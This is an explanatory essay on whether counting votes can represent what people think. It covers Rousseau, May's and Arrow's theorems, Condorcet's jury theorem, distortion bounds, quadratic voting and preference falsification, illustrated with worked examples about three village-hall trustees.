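# Can counting votes represent what people think? The limits of preference aggregation

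## What a vote records and why votes are counted

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn the votes, rankings or judgements of many people into one collective result. It covers elections, referendums, jury verdicts and committee decisions. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the mid-twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as "a cluster of models and results". Many of these results concern what a rule does with its inputs, such as whether it treats voters alike or can produce a circular collective ranking.

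People usually want a vote to show what the public thinks. After a referendum, for example, politicians and newspapers talk about the result as the country's opinion. A fair procedure does not establish that the count represents that opinion. A person's opinion on a public matter includes reasons, some strength of feeling and often a good deal of doubt, while a ballot marked with a cross records only the option chosen.

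### Rousseau's two wills

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the classic statement of this worry in *The Social Contract* (1762). In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* (Standard Ebooks edition), he distinguishes the general will, which considers only the common interest, from the will of all, which is "no more than a sum of particular wills". If everyone votes for private advantage, the total measures only private advantage, however large the majority.

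Rousseau still relies on counting. He writes that if we remove from the particular wills the pluses and minuses that cancel one another, the general will remains as the sum of the differences, though it is not obvious how this subtraction is supposed to work. The chapter *Voting* explains the role of counting more plainly. When a law comes before the assembly, the citizens have to say whether it conforms to the general will. Each vote gives one citizen's opinion on that question, and the tally reveals the answer. A citizen in the minority learns that he was mistaken about what the general will was.

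So for Rousseau a vote is reliable evidence of the general will only under certain conditions. Citizens must have adequate information, must not communicate with one another beforehand, and must not form factions, because a faction's members vote as one. The majority must also still have "all the qualities of the general will", which Rousseau concedes it can lose. He takes near-unanimity as a sign of a healthy state, but adds that unanimity also returns at the other extreme, when citizens have fallen into servitude and vote from fear. The totals alone therefore do not show whether the majority still has those qualities.

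### One profile, several meanings

Suppose three trustees of a village hall, Ada, Ben and Cleo, must decide what to do with a legacy. They can mend the roof, buy a piano or bank the money. Ada likes the roof best, then the piano, then the bank. That ranking is her preference ordering. Ben's is roof, bank, piano, and Cleo's is piano, bank, roof. The list of all three orderings is a profile. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any profile the trustees might produce and returns a collective choice or ranking.

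One such rule counts first places, and the roof wins by two to one. Another compares the options in pairs. The roof beats both the piano and the bank by two to one, and the piano beats the bank by the same margin, so the collective ranking is roof, piano, bank. A rule that always copies Ada's ordering also fits the definition. Theorists keep the definition this wide so that they can compare good rules with bad ones. But the function's only input is the profile, so nothing else the trustees had in mind can affect the result.

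The three now vote on the roof against the piano alone. Ada and Ben choose the roof and Cleo chooses the piano, a profile with the same shape as the three-member example that List (2017) uses to introduce the subject in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*. Ada sits under the leak every Tuesday and wants it to stop, so her vote is a report of a preference. Ben never uses the hall. He has looked at the rafters and concluded that the village will lose the building if nobody repairs it, so his vote is a judgement about what is right or true, and it could be false. Cleo knows the other two will outvote her, but she votes for the piano to express her support for the choir she has sung in for thirty years.

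Rousseau would have objected to Ada's vote, although she votes the same way as Ben. He argues in *That the General Will Is Indestructible* that a citizen who votes for his own advantage commits the fault of "answering something different from what he is asked". The central models of modern social choice theory instead take preference orderings as their inputs, and under them a voter who reports a private want has done nothing wrong.

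Both discuss expression less. The closest Rousseau comes is his description of the Roman senate under the emperors, where fear and flattery turned voting into acclamation. He repeats a story from Tacitus that under Otho, the senators cursed his rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that if Vitellius ever came to power, he could not tell what any one of them had said. Nobody could tell from this what the senators really thought of Vitellius. Cleo's gesture is free and sincere, but the same difficulty applies. Her mark shows which side she stood on, and perhaps little about how she would spend the money if the choice were hers.

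### The case for counting

Theorists have made strong arguments for counting votes, even though it is hard to say what a vote means. Three of these arguments, all for majority rule between two options, have become standard.

The mathematician Kenneth May gave a procedural argument for majority rule. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) sets out four conditions, described here in today's terms. Universal domain requires the rule to return a result for every possible combination of votes. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if voters swap ballots. Neutrality requires the result to reverse if every voter switches sides. Positive responsiveness requires that a change of votes towards an option never hurts it, and that such a change breaks a tie in its favour. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies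 all four.

The trustees' case is small enough to check by hand. With three voters, two options and no abstentions, there are eight possible profiles. A rule can assign the roof, the piano or a tie to each profile, so there are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible rules. Anonymity leaves 81, because the result can depend only on the number of votes for the roof, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Neutrality leaves nine, because the result for one roof vote must be the opposite of the result for two, and the result for none must be the opposite of the result for three.

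Positive responsiveness rules out eight of the nine. If two votes for the roof produced a tie, then by neutrality one vote would too, and a trustee who switched from the piano to the roof would not break the tie. If two votes for the roof made the piano win, then by neutrality one vote would make the roof win, and the roof would lose by gaining a supporter. So the roof must win with two votes, and therefore also with three.

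None of the conditions is redundant. In *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, a set of slides named after May's paper, Hansen (2009) gives, for each condition, a rule that breaks only that one. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity, requiring a two-thirds majority for one of the options breaks neutrality, and declaring a tie unless everyone agrees breaks positive responsiveness, at least in groups of more than a few people.

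Critics focus on that last condition. *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates* (Krukowski, 2023) notes that some regard it as too strong. Their concern is understandable, because the condition requires a single changed vote to settle a tie among millions. Rousseau would probably have rejected either this condition or neutrality, because he held that the more serious the question, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity, with a majority of one enough only for urgent business. Requiring more than a simple majority either favours the status quo or leaves some clear majorities without a decision.

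May's theorem also covers only two options. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2004) extends its reasoning to counting first choices among several options, provided that the ballots collect nothing but first choices. The case for any one rule is much weaker when ballots collect full rankings of three or more options, as Arrow's impossibility theorem shows. Within its limits, May's argument is very hard to reject. But it concerns only the fair treatment of votes, and it holds whether they came from Ada's discomfort, Ben's inspection or Cleo's loyalty, so it does not establish what the result represents.

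Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies when the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, as when a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty. Condorcet assumed that each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half and less than 1, and that the voters' judgements are independent of one another given the correct answer. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

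The effect is large even when each voter is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip. With 101 independent voters, each right with probability 0.55, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are. The probability of this is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 51 through 101 correct votes, which is about 0.84. With 1,001 such voters, it is above 0.999. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet used the model to argue that wider participation makes a correct decision more likely. If the two possible answers are equally probable at the outset, no other aggregation rule is more reliable than majority rule.

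This is the nearest thing to a proof that counting can reveal something beyond the count, and it closely resembles Rousseau's picture of citizens who vote on the general will without consulting one another. But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If p is 0.45, the same 101 voters are right with probability 0.16, and adding voters lowers that probability. If p is 0.55 but the voters follow five independent opinion leaders, in blocs of about twenty each, the majority is only as reliable as a majority of five, which is right with probability 0.59. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports work suggesting that under realistic assumptions the probability levels off below 1, because jurors who all see the same misleading evidence will make the same mistake. It also cites Dietrich's argument that nobody can have evidence for Condorcet's two assumptions at once, even when both are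 true. These problems don't refute the theorem, but they mean that a large majority proves little until one knows how the voters formed their views.

The remaining argument needs no correct answer. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which issues will come up or which side she will take. She wants the rule under which decisions will most often go her way. If each member of a committee of five is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the rest, then majority rule gives her the outcome she prefers 11 times in 16. If passing a proposal takes four votes, the figure drops to 10 in 16, and if it takes all five, to 17 in 32, hardly better than tossing a coin. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, supplied the general proof. Give a voter a utility of 1 when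 the outcome matches her preference and 0 when it does not. Among rules that treat voters alike, majority rule then gives each of them the highest expected utility. (A dictator would do better under dictatorship, but only the dictator.)

The proof rests on the fact that, for any profile of preferences, majority rule satisfies at least as many people as the opposite decision would. No other rule can therefore satisfy a higher expected number of people, whatever the probability of each profile. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) adds a test for any voting rule. A rule fails if every voter can expect to lose at least as often as she wins, because reversing all its decisions would then leave nobody worse off. The only rules that pass under all probabilities of preferences are majority rules, weighted or unweighted, that leave no ties.

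The Rae-Taylor result depends on assuming that all voters have equal stakes, so each satisfied voter adds exactly 1 to the total, however much or little she cared. Rae acknowledged this in a footnote and set the "problem of intensity" aside as intractable.

As the group grows, Condorcet's argument gets stronger and Rae's gets weaker. The figures below use the earlier assumptions: in the middle column, each voter has a 0.55 probability of being right, and in the last, each has an even chance of favouring either side.

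| Voters | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that a given voter gets the outcome she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | 0.51 |

If votes are judgements, a large electorate is very good at finding the right answer. If they are reports of wants, majority rule is still the best even-handed rule for an electorate of any size, but in a large electorate of evenly divided, independent voters, it gives each voter what they want only slightly more often than a coin toss would. We therefore need to know which kind of vote we are counting before deciding how much the result proves, and real electorates probably cast a mixture. Condorcet's theorem applies when all the voters are like Ben, and Rae's applies when they are all like Ada. Neither was designed for voters like Cleo, or for an electorate that includes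 all three kinds.

### Three complaints about the result

People who say that a vote failed to represent what voters think may mean any of three complaints, and they often confuse them. It helps to ask what would fix each one.

Sometimes the ballot records too little. Cleo's cross does not show whether she minds losing, and Ben's does not show that he looked at the rafters or how sure he is of what he saw. All of that existed before the vote and was lost when they marked their papers. A more detailed ballot might keep some of it.

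A different complaint is that the count combines votes badly. Even if every voter ranked every option, two reasonable rules could pick different winners from the same rankings, or majorities could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A more detailed ballot would not fix this, but a better rule might, if there is one.

The last complaint is that voters had no opinion of their own before someone asked for it. Perhaps Ben had no view about the roof until Ada took him up the ladder, and would have formed a different one if Cleo had gone along. Perhaps Cleo's preference for the piano is really the choir's, and she brought it to the meeting as its member. In neither case did the ballot lose an opinion the voter already held, and no rule for combining votes could recover separate prior opinions that the voters never had. List cites evidence that discussion sometimes changes people's minds, which supports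 the first possibility. The second is close to what Rousseau feared from factions, which he said leave only as many votes as there are associations. By his reckoning, a thousand ballots marked as two parties advised would contain only two votes, even if every ballot were correct.

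## What a single ballot leaves out

A cross on a ballot leaves out how strongly the voter feels, their doubts and their reasons. It also leaves out any option not printed on the ballot, such as selling the village hall. If the trustees had collected full rankings, Ben's ballot would have added only one fact, that he prefers the bank to the piano. Researchers have worked hardest on intensity, probably because it is the easiest of these things to express as a number.

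### What it costs to ignore intensity

Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and we could measure how much each person would benefit on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifty-one of them value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, so they hardly care which wins. The other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the majority vote with a total benefit of 51 × 0.51, or about 26.0. The total for B would have been 51 × 0.49 + 49, or about 74.0, which is about 2.8 times as much.

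The distortion of a rule is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible sets of voters and benefits, where the ratio is the total benefit of the best option divided by the total benefit of the option the rule picks from the ballots. A rule with a distortion of 1 would always pick the best option. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein. The 2021 paper also gives the limiting case for two options, in which half the voters are nearly indifferent and the other half care a great deal. A rule that picks the option preferred by the nearly indifferent half gets a third of the possible benefit, so the distortion is 3. The example above is already close to this case.

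The figures get much worse with more options. Plurality rule elects the option with the most first choices, so with n voters and m options, the winner has at least n/m first choices. Assume, as most of this literature does, that each voter's benefits add up to 1. Each voter then gets at least 1/m from her favourite, so the winner's total benefit is at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n, so the best option's total is at most m² times the winner's. With ten options, this guarantees only that the winner provides at least a hundredth of the best option's total benefit.

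Under this assumption, full rankings barely improve the guarantee. Suppose n voters rank ten options. Eight of the options each come first on an eighth of the ballots, and the other two each come second on half of them. If a rule elects one of the eight, its supporters may be people who get 0.1 from every option, and it may be worth nothing to anyone else, for a total of n/80. The half of the electorate that excludes those supporters may get 0.5 each from their shared second choice, for a total of n/4, which is 20 times as much. If the rule elects a second-placed option instead, that option may be worth nothing to anybody. Every rule that makes a definite choice faces this problem, and its worst case grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, has no finite bound.

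The worst case is less severe if benefits have some structure. In the metric model, voters and options are points in a shared space, such as a political spectrum, and a voter's dissatisfaction is her distance from the winner. If two options lie close together, no voter can find them very different, which rules out many of the most extreme cases. Two opposed voters are still enough to force a ratio of 3, because one may sit exactly at her favourite while the other sits midway between the options, and the ballots do not show which is which. If the ballots contain full rankings, the ratio need not exceed 3, however many options there are.

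A rule can do even better by choosing the winner with a suitably weighted lottery. The best proven guarantee for lotteries was 2.753 until August 2026, when *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) and independent work by Frank reduced it to 2.5. A month later, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to 2.1248. No lottery can get below 2.11264, so little further improvement is possible.

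| What the rule uses | Worst case if each voter's benefits add up to 1 | Worst case if costs are distances |
|---|---|---|
| First choices only | grows with m² | grows with m |
| Full rankings | grows with m² | 3 |
| Full rankings and a lottery | grows with √m | between 2.113 and 2.125 |

These guarantees are for the worst-case electorate, so they can be a poor guide to ordinary ones. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) replaces the fixed ballots with noisy ones, in which a voter is more likely to rank an option highly the more she values it. Plurality then does much worse than the Borda count, because several good options can split the vote and let a weaker one win. This result fits most people's intuitions better. It also makes sense because voters with weak preferences often rank options against those preferences in this model, so the totals partly reflect how strongly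 people feel.

### Why Arrow left intensity out

All of these figures compare one person's benefit with another's, which the ballots don't justify. Suppose one unit on the majority's scale equals 49 units on the minority's. A's total is then about 1,274.5 and B's about 1,273.5, so the majority chose correctly after all, even though every ballot is the same as before. Shah (2026) points out in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that rescaling a voter's benefits never changes her ranking, which is why researchers have to assume that everyone's benefits add up to the same amount. This assumption gives voters equal weight, but it is a choice about fairness rather than a measured fact.

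Arrow excluded intensity for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view, taken from the neoclassical economists, that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". We can watch Ada choose the roof over the piano, and by offering her gambles we can even learn how much she prefers it, relative to the gap she sees between the piano and the bank. But no choice she makes will show whether her discomfort under the leak is greater than Cleo's disappointment about the choir. So Arrow's aggregation rules take only preference orderings, and his impossibility theorem applies to rules of that kind.

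Amartya Sen replied that the exclusion causes much of the trouble. In one of his examples, three people share a cake and each wants as much as possible. Any two of them can form a majority to take a slice from the third, even when the third is already the poorest. The rankings are the same whether the third person is rich or starving, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat both cases alike. Sen also argued, in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), that we don't need an exact exchange rate between people to compare them. For example, we can reasonably say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. In the 51–49 example, B is the better choice at any exchange rate up to about 48 to 1, and most people would be comfortable betting that the true rate is in that range.

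I think this reply succeeds against the claim that comparison is meaningless, but it helps less with designing a ballot. A planner can investigate directly who is poorest, while a returning officer has only what voters choose to report, and voters know that their reports will affect the result.

### Asking voters for more

Score voting asks each voter to give every option a number, say from 0 to 100, and elects the option with the highest total. If everyone in the example scores honestly, B wins by 7,399 to 2,601. But if the 51 all give A 100 and B 0, A wins by 5,100 to 4,900, the same result as a show of hands. This is less of a danger here than it looks, because at least 49 of the 51 would have to exaggerate as much as possible for a gain of 0.02 each. In a contest where both sides care, everyone has a reason to use the ends of the scale, and the scores then show little more than which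 option each voter prefers.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment in *A Theory of Measuring, Electing, and Ranking* (2007). Voters grade each option in ordinary words such as "excellent", "acceptable" and "reject", and the option with the highest median grade wins. Balinski and Laraki hoped voters would agree more on what these words mean than on what numbers mean. Using the median also limits exaggeration, because a voter who has already graded an option above its median cannot raise that median by grading the option higher.

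But the median is insensitive to strong feelings for the same reason that it resists exaggeration. If the 51 grade both options "acceptable", the medians tie. The tie-breaking procedure then removes median grades one at a time until the options differ, which favours B. If the 51 grade A just one step higher than B, A wins, whether the other 49 mildly dislike A or dread it. Majority judgment collects valuable information that a ranking lacks, since it records whether voters think an option is any good, but it reflects little of how strongly they prefer one option to another.

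A more modest idea is to keep the ranking and let voters mark where their preference is strong. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both rank pizza above steak and steak above a burger. Alice would happily eat any of them, but Bob is a vegetarian and can eat only the pizza. If voters have to mark every strong preference, a deterministic rule can sometimes beat the usual guarantee of 3 in the metric model. If marking is optional, the guarantee stays at 3, because a missing mark may mean only that the voter didn't bother. Ignoring the marks that voters do supply can still lead to a worse choice. Suppose there are ten options, and a strong preference means that the better option is at most half as far from the voter as the other. Ignoring the marks can then multiply the total distance from voters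 to the winner by at least 2.8.

A little extra information can also help a lot in the other model. Abbaszadeh and colleagues cite a result that asking each voter for the exact value of one option, in addition to her ranking, reduces the worst case from growing with m² to growing with m. This again relies on the voter knowing that value and reporting it truthfully.

### Making voters pay for intensity

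Quadratic voting tries to avoid that reliance by letting voters buy more votes to show stronger preferences. Buying v votes costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. *Voting Squared* cites the danger that a majority will tyrannise a minority as a reason to look for an alternative to majority rule.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, explain why v votes should cost v². Let u be a voter's stake, meaning what she would gain if her side won instead of losing, and let p be the chance that one more vote changes the result. An extra vote is then worth pu to her. If she already has v votes, the marginal cost of another is 2v, the derivative of v². She stops buying when the gain equals the cost, so pu = 2v and v = pu/2. If all voters have the same p, each buys votes in proportion to her stake, and the side with the larger total stake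 wins.

Only a quadratic price has this property, because only a quadratic function has a linear derivative. If each vote had a fixed price, a voter would buy none when pu was below the price and as many as she could afford when it was above. If v votes cost v³, the number she bought would rise only with the square root of her stake.

In the example, each of the 51 majority voters has a stake of 0.51 − 0.49, or 0.02, and each of the 49 minority voters has a stake of 1. If a minority voter buys 10 votes for 100 credits, a majority voter buys 0.2 votes for 0.04 credits. B wins by 490 votes to 10.2. B also has the greater total benefit, and the vote reaches this result without anyone having to ask voters how much they care.

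The most obvious objection is that quadratic voting favours the rich. If the credits are money, votes are proportional to what people would pay, and a poor voter will pay less than a rich one for the same benefit. In the example, B would lose if money mattered more than about 48 times as much to the 49 as to the 51. That gap is extreme, but most contests are closer than this one, and a much smaller gap would reverse them. *Impartiality and Democracy* describes how theorists have moved towards giving voters special credits instead of using money. In the version that *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) considers most likely in practice, voters spread a fixed budget over several issues.

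An equal budget removes the advantage of wealth, but a voter's spending then shows only how much she cares about an issue compared with the others on the list. Somebody with a great deal at stake on every issue gets no more influence than somebody who finds all of them mildly interesting. The budget in effect treats everyone's total stake as equal, much as everyone's benefits are scaled to add up to 1 in the distortion literature. This may be right for a democracy, but it uses a rule about fairness to settle the comparison between persons that Arrow objected to.

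Collusion is a more technical worry. One person pays 100 credits for ten votes, but ten people who cast one vote each pay only ten credits between them. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) notes that voters who trade in secret can therefore buy votes at a linear price. If ten allies with equal stakes act for their joint benefit, each vote is also worth ten times as much to the group as to one member, so every member buys ten times as many as she would alone. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argues that this makes collusion a bigger problem than it is under ordinary voting. The damage is limited because a selfish member would be tempted to let the others pay. But *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2016) points out that people who vote out of loyalty to a group feel no such temptation, and can have much the same effect without any agreement.

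Kaplow and Kominers' main objection seems to me the most serious one for large electorates. The derivation requires voters to judge their own influence correctly, and that influence is tiny. A voter who would gain $10,000 if her side won, and whose vote has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, should buy 0.005 votes at a cost of $0.000025. People who have bothered to vote will probably round this up, perhaps to one vote for a dollar. Each person who does this has as much weight as 200 people who calculate correctly. If many voters round up, the result will be close to one person, one vote, at least among those who turn out.

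Even voters who calculated perfectly would not all have the same influence. Lalley and Weyl show that when one side has the larger average stake, a rare extremist on the other side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. They also prove that the expected loss from such cases shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, so in their model the problem matters little in large elections. However, the model does not include voters who round their spending up to a dollar.

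### From the voter's mind to the ballot

Quadratic voting and the other repairs assume that a voter has a preference, that it reflects her own stake, and that she votes to get what she prefers. Sen attacked the second assumption in *Rational Fools* (1977). He complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what ought to happen and her actual choices. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes her feel worse, from commitment, where she acts on a principle even though she expects it to leave her worse off.

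Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. This reply works only if the first boy would have enjoyed giving up the large apple. If he would have taken the small one out of politeness, his choice would not have shown which apple he wanted.

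Ben votes for the roof out of something like commitment, since he never uses the hall. If the trustees used scores, Ada's 90 for the roof would measure how much the leak bothers her, and Ben's 90 would measure how important he thinks saving the building is. It is unclear what their total of 180 would measure. Sen suggested that we might need rankings of rankings to describe which preferences a person would rather have or act on. I don't know of a practical ballot that collects these, and find it hard to imagine one.

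In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky question whether voters are trying to get an outcome. They compare voting in a large election to cheering at a match, which people do to show whose side they are on and not because they expect it to change the score. In Kaplow and Kominers' example, a voter with $10,000 at stake and a one in a million chance of deciding the election gives up an expected one cent if she votes against her own interest. If she gets more than a cent's worth of satisfaction from appearing generous, patriotic, or angry, she will vote that way. She might choose differently if the decision were hers alone, and so might everyone who voted with her. The chance can be even smaller. Kaplow and Kominers cite an estimate that a vote in the 2008 American presidential election had about a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive.

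A good reply to this is that voters may care about other people. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) observe that in a larger electorate each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people. If a voter believes that the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election has an expected value of $500 to that voter, who therefore has good reason to think about consequences. Expressive votes are also not necessarily bad evidence of opinion, since people sometimes express support for what they sincerely believe in.

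Social pressure can also make what people express differ from what they want. Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and set out its consequences in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Ten villagers might all privately want to sell the hall. One will say so unprompted, another will say so once one person has spoken, the next once two have, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the first villager becomes slightly more cautious and waits for somebody else to start, nobody speaks, and selling appears to have no support although all ten still want it. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the collapse of the East European communist regimes in 1989 surprised almost everyone.

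A secret ballot on the sale would produce ten votes in favour in either case, so here even the simplest ballot encourages more honesty than any open discussion in the village. Kuran thought this protection was incomplete, because if supporting a policy is shameful enough, no serious candidate will propose it, and its supporters will have nobody to vote for even in private. Parties also offer bundles of policies, so a party that opposes reform may win because of its tax plans while newspapers report that the country has rejected reform.

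Over time, falsification can also change private preferences. If everyone who dislikes an institution keeps quiet, the next generation never hears the case against it and may come to support it sincerely. This is one way people develop what Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called adaptive preferences, where they stop wanting what they cannot have. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. It is very unlikely that the widows were healthier, and they had probably learned to expect less.

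A score or a budget of credits would record such low expectations accurately, and a rule that maximised total benefit would send the widows less help. But discounting votes on these grounds would be dangerous. People also adjust their wants for good reasons, as when someone gives up a career she was never suited to and is happier for it, and an official who could overrule any preference that seemed adaptive could overrule nearly any preference. Elster's own test is whether the person chose the change deliberately or it happened without her awareness. Applying this test requires knowing her history, which a ballot doesn't record.

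### Doubt, missing options and reasons

Richer ballots capture intensity best, but only if voters report honestly or face a price they understand. They can also capture some of voters' doubt. Suppose Ben's inspection gives him a 0.9 chance of being right about the roof, while Ada and Cleo each have a 0.6 chance, and all three judge independently. A majority of the three is right with probability 0.79, so the group would do better to follow Ben. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that the most reliable rule weights each voter by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's chance of being right. Ben's weight is about 2.2 and the others' are about 0.4 each, so his vote outweighs theirs combined.

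A ballot could ask voters how confident they are and use the answers to set these weights. But people who claim to be 90 per cent sure are not always right nine times out of ten, so the formula would give overconfident voters extra influence. The method works best for voters with a track record to check against, such as weather forecasters, and most citizens don't have one.

Options missing from the ballot are a harder problem. Volunteers might be able to mend the roof for half the price, leaving enough for a second-hand piano, and all three trustees might prefer this to anything on the ballot. Votes on the roof, the piano and the bank would not reveal that preference, however detailed the scores. A blank line for suggestions helps a little, but if only Ada thinks of the volunteers, her suggestion will get just one vote until she tells the others about it.

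Scores, grades and credits cannot record voters' reasons. Suppose that a surveyor visits after the vote and finds that the rafters are sound, though the roof still leaks. Ben's case for the roof no longer holds, though Ada's does. If the trustees kept only the totals, they cannot tell which votes depended on the rafters. They could have printed a box for reasons on the ballot, but a rule that adds up numbers cannot use what people write there, because reasons cannot be added. Somebody has to read them, find out whether they are true, and work out whether they justify choosing the roof.

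## Why the same ballots can yield different winners or none

Even when voters have clear preferences, rank every option and report their rankings honestly, the result can depend on which method officials use to count the ballots.

### Three winners from a hundred ballots

A hundred voters choose between three candidates: L from the left, M from the middle, and R from the right. Forty rank L first, then M, then R. Thirty-five rank R first, then M, then L. The other 25 rank M first, then R, then L.

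Plurality rule counts only first choices, so L wins with 40. Another method is a runoff rule, which Americans call ranked choice or instant-runoff voting. The candidate with the fewest first choices drops out, that candidate's ballots pass to the next candidate on each, and this repeats until someone has a majority. Here M drops out, M's 25 ballots pass to R, and R beats L by 60 to 40.

With three candidates, the Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for a last. M gets 125 points, R 95 and L 80. A randomly drawn voter therefore prefers M to a randomly drawn rival 62.5 per cent of the time. M also wins both one-to-one contests, by 60 to 40 against L and 65 to 35 against R, which makes M the Condorcet winner. The Copeland rule scores each candidate by one-to-one wins minus losses, so it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

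| Rule | L | M | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, first choices | 40 | 25 | 35 | L |
| Runoff, final round | 40 | out | 60 | R |
| Borda, points | 80 | 125 | 95 | M |
| Copeland, wins minus losses | −2 | 2 | 0 | M |

All four rules treat voters alike and candidates alike, so we cannot use May's conditions of anonymity and neutrality to choose among them. L seems to have the weakest claim to win because L would lose to either rival by 20 votes. But R's supporters can fairly point out that only a quarter of the voters put M first.

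*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, in which the winner depended on how the ballots were counted. The Republican Kurt Wright had the most first choices, the Progressive Bob Kiss won the runoff and took office, and the Democrat Andy Montroll would have beaten each of the others head to head.

The Borda count and head-to-head majority votes can also produce different winners. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie 2009) gives an example in which 51 voters rank A, B, C, 35 rank B, C, A, and 14 rank C, B, A. A beats each rival by 51 to 49. B wins the Borda count by 135 points to A's 102, because nobody ranks B last and 49 people rank A last. There is a good argument for each result, and the ballots give no reason to prefer one argument over the other.

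### Majorities that run in a circle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Ben, the trustee who had feared for the building, changes his ranking because the surveyor reports that the rafters are sound. He now ranks banking the legacy first, the roof second and the piano last. Ada still ranks roof, piano, bank, and Cleo still ranks piano, bank, roof.

Ada and Ben prefer the roof to the piano, Ada and Cleo prefer the piano to the bank, and Ben and Cleo prefer the bank to the roof. Each of the three trustees has a consistent ranking, but their majorities form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. The Borda count and the Copeland rule both produce a three-way tie.

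The trustees might vote on two options at a time and drop the loser. If they start with the roof against the piano, the roof wins and then loses to the bank. If they start with the piano against the bank, the piano wins and then loses to the roof. If they start with the bank against the roof, the bank wins and then loses to the piano. A chair who knows the three rankings can make any option win by holding it back for the second vote.

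### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule could turn voters' rankings into a collective ranking while meeting five conditions. Universal domain, which May's theorem also uses, requires the rule to work for every possible combination of voters' rankings. Collective ordering requires the result always to be a proper ranking, without cycles. The Pareto principle requires that if everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks above y collectively. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective order of x and y to depend only on how each voter orders x and y. Non-dictatorship requires that no voter's preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that with two or more voters and three or more options, no rule satisfies all five.

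The trustees' cycle shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the rule gives Ada and Cleo their way whenever they agree. Both prefer the piano to the bank, so the rule ranks the piano above the bank. If it also ranks the roof above the bank, Ada prevails alone, because Ben and Cleo prefer the bank to the roof. If it does not, it must rank the roof below the piano, and Cleo prevails alone, because Ada and Ben prefer the roof to the piano. By independence, whoever prevails alone must prevail again whenever the trustees split the same way on that pair, wherever they rank the third option.

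A voter who can decide one pair can then decide the others. Suppose Ada can put the roof above the bank against the others' wishes. She ranks roof, bank, piano, while Ben and Cleo both put the bank above the roof and above the piano. The group ranks the roof above the bank because Ada prevails, and the bank above the piano because everyone agrees. It must therefore rank the roof above the piano, whatever Ben and Cleo think of that pair. Similar steps cover every pair. In a larger electorate, the Pareto principle means that all the voters together can decide any pair, and repeating the splitting argument on smaller and smaller groups leads to a single voter, who is a dictator.

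Any rule for ranked ballots must therefore violate at least one of the theorem's conditions. Hardly anybody would accept a dictator, or a rule that can rank x below y when every voter prefers x. Giving up collective ordering leads back to majority votes between pairs of options, which can cycle and let the chair influence the result by choosing the order of votes. Giving up universal domain prevents majority cycles if voters' rankings fit a single shared line of options, but officials cannot turn away voters whose rankings don't fit. The theorem does not cover scores and grades because they are not rankings, but they bring back the problem of comparing one person's 90 with another's.

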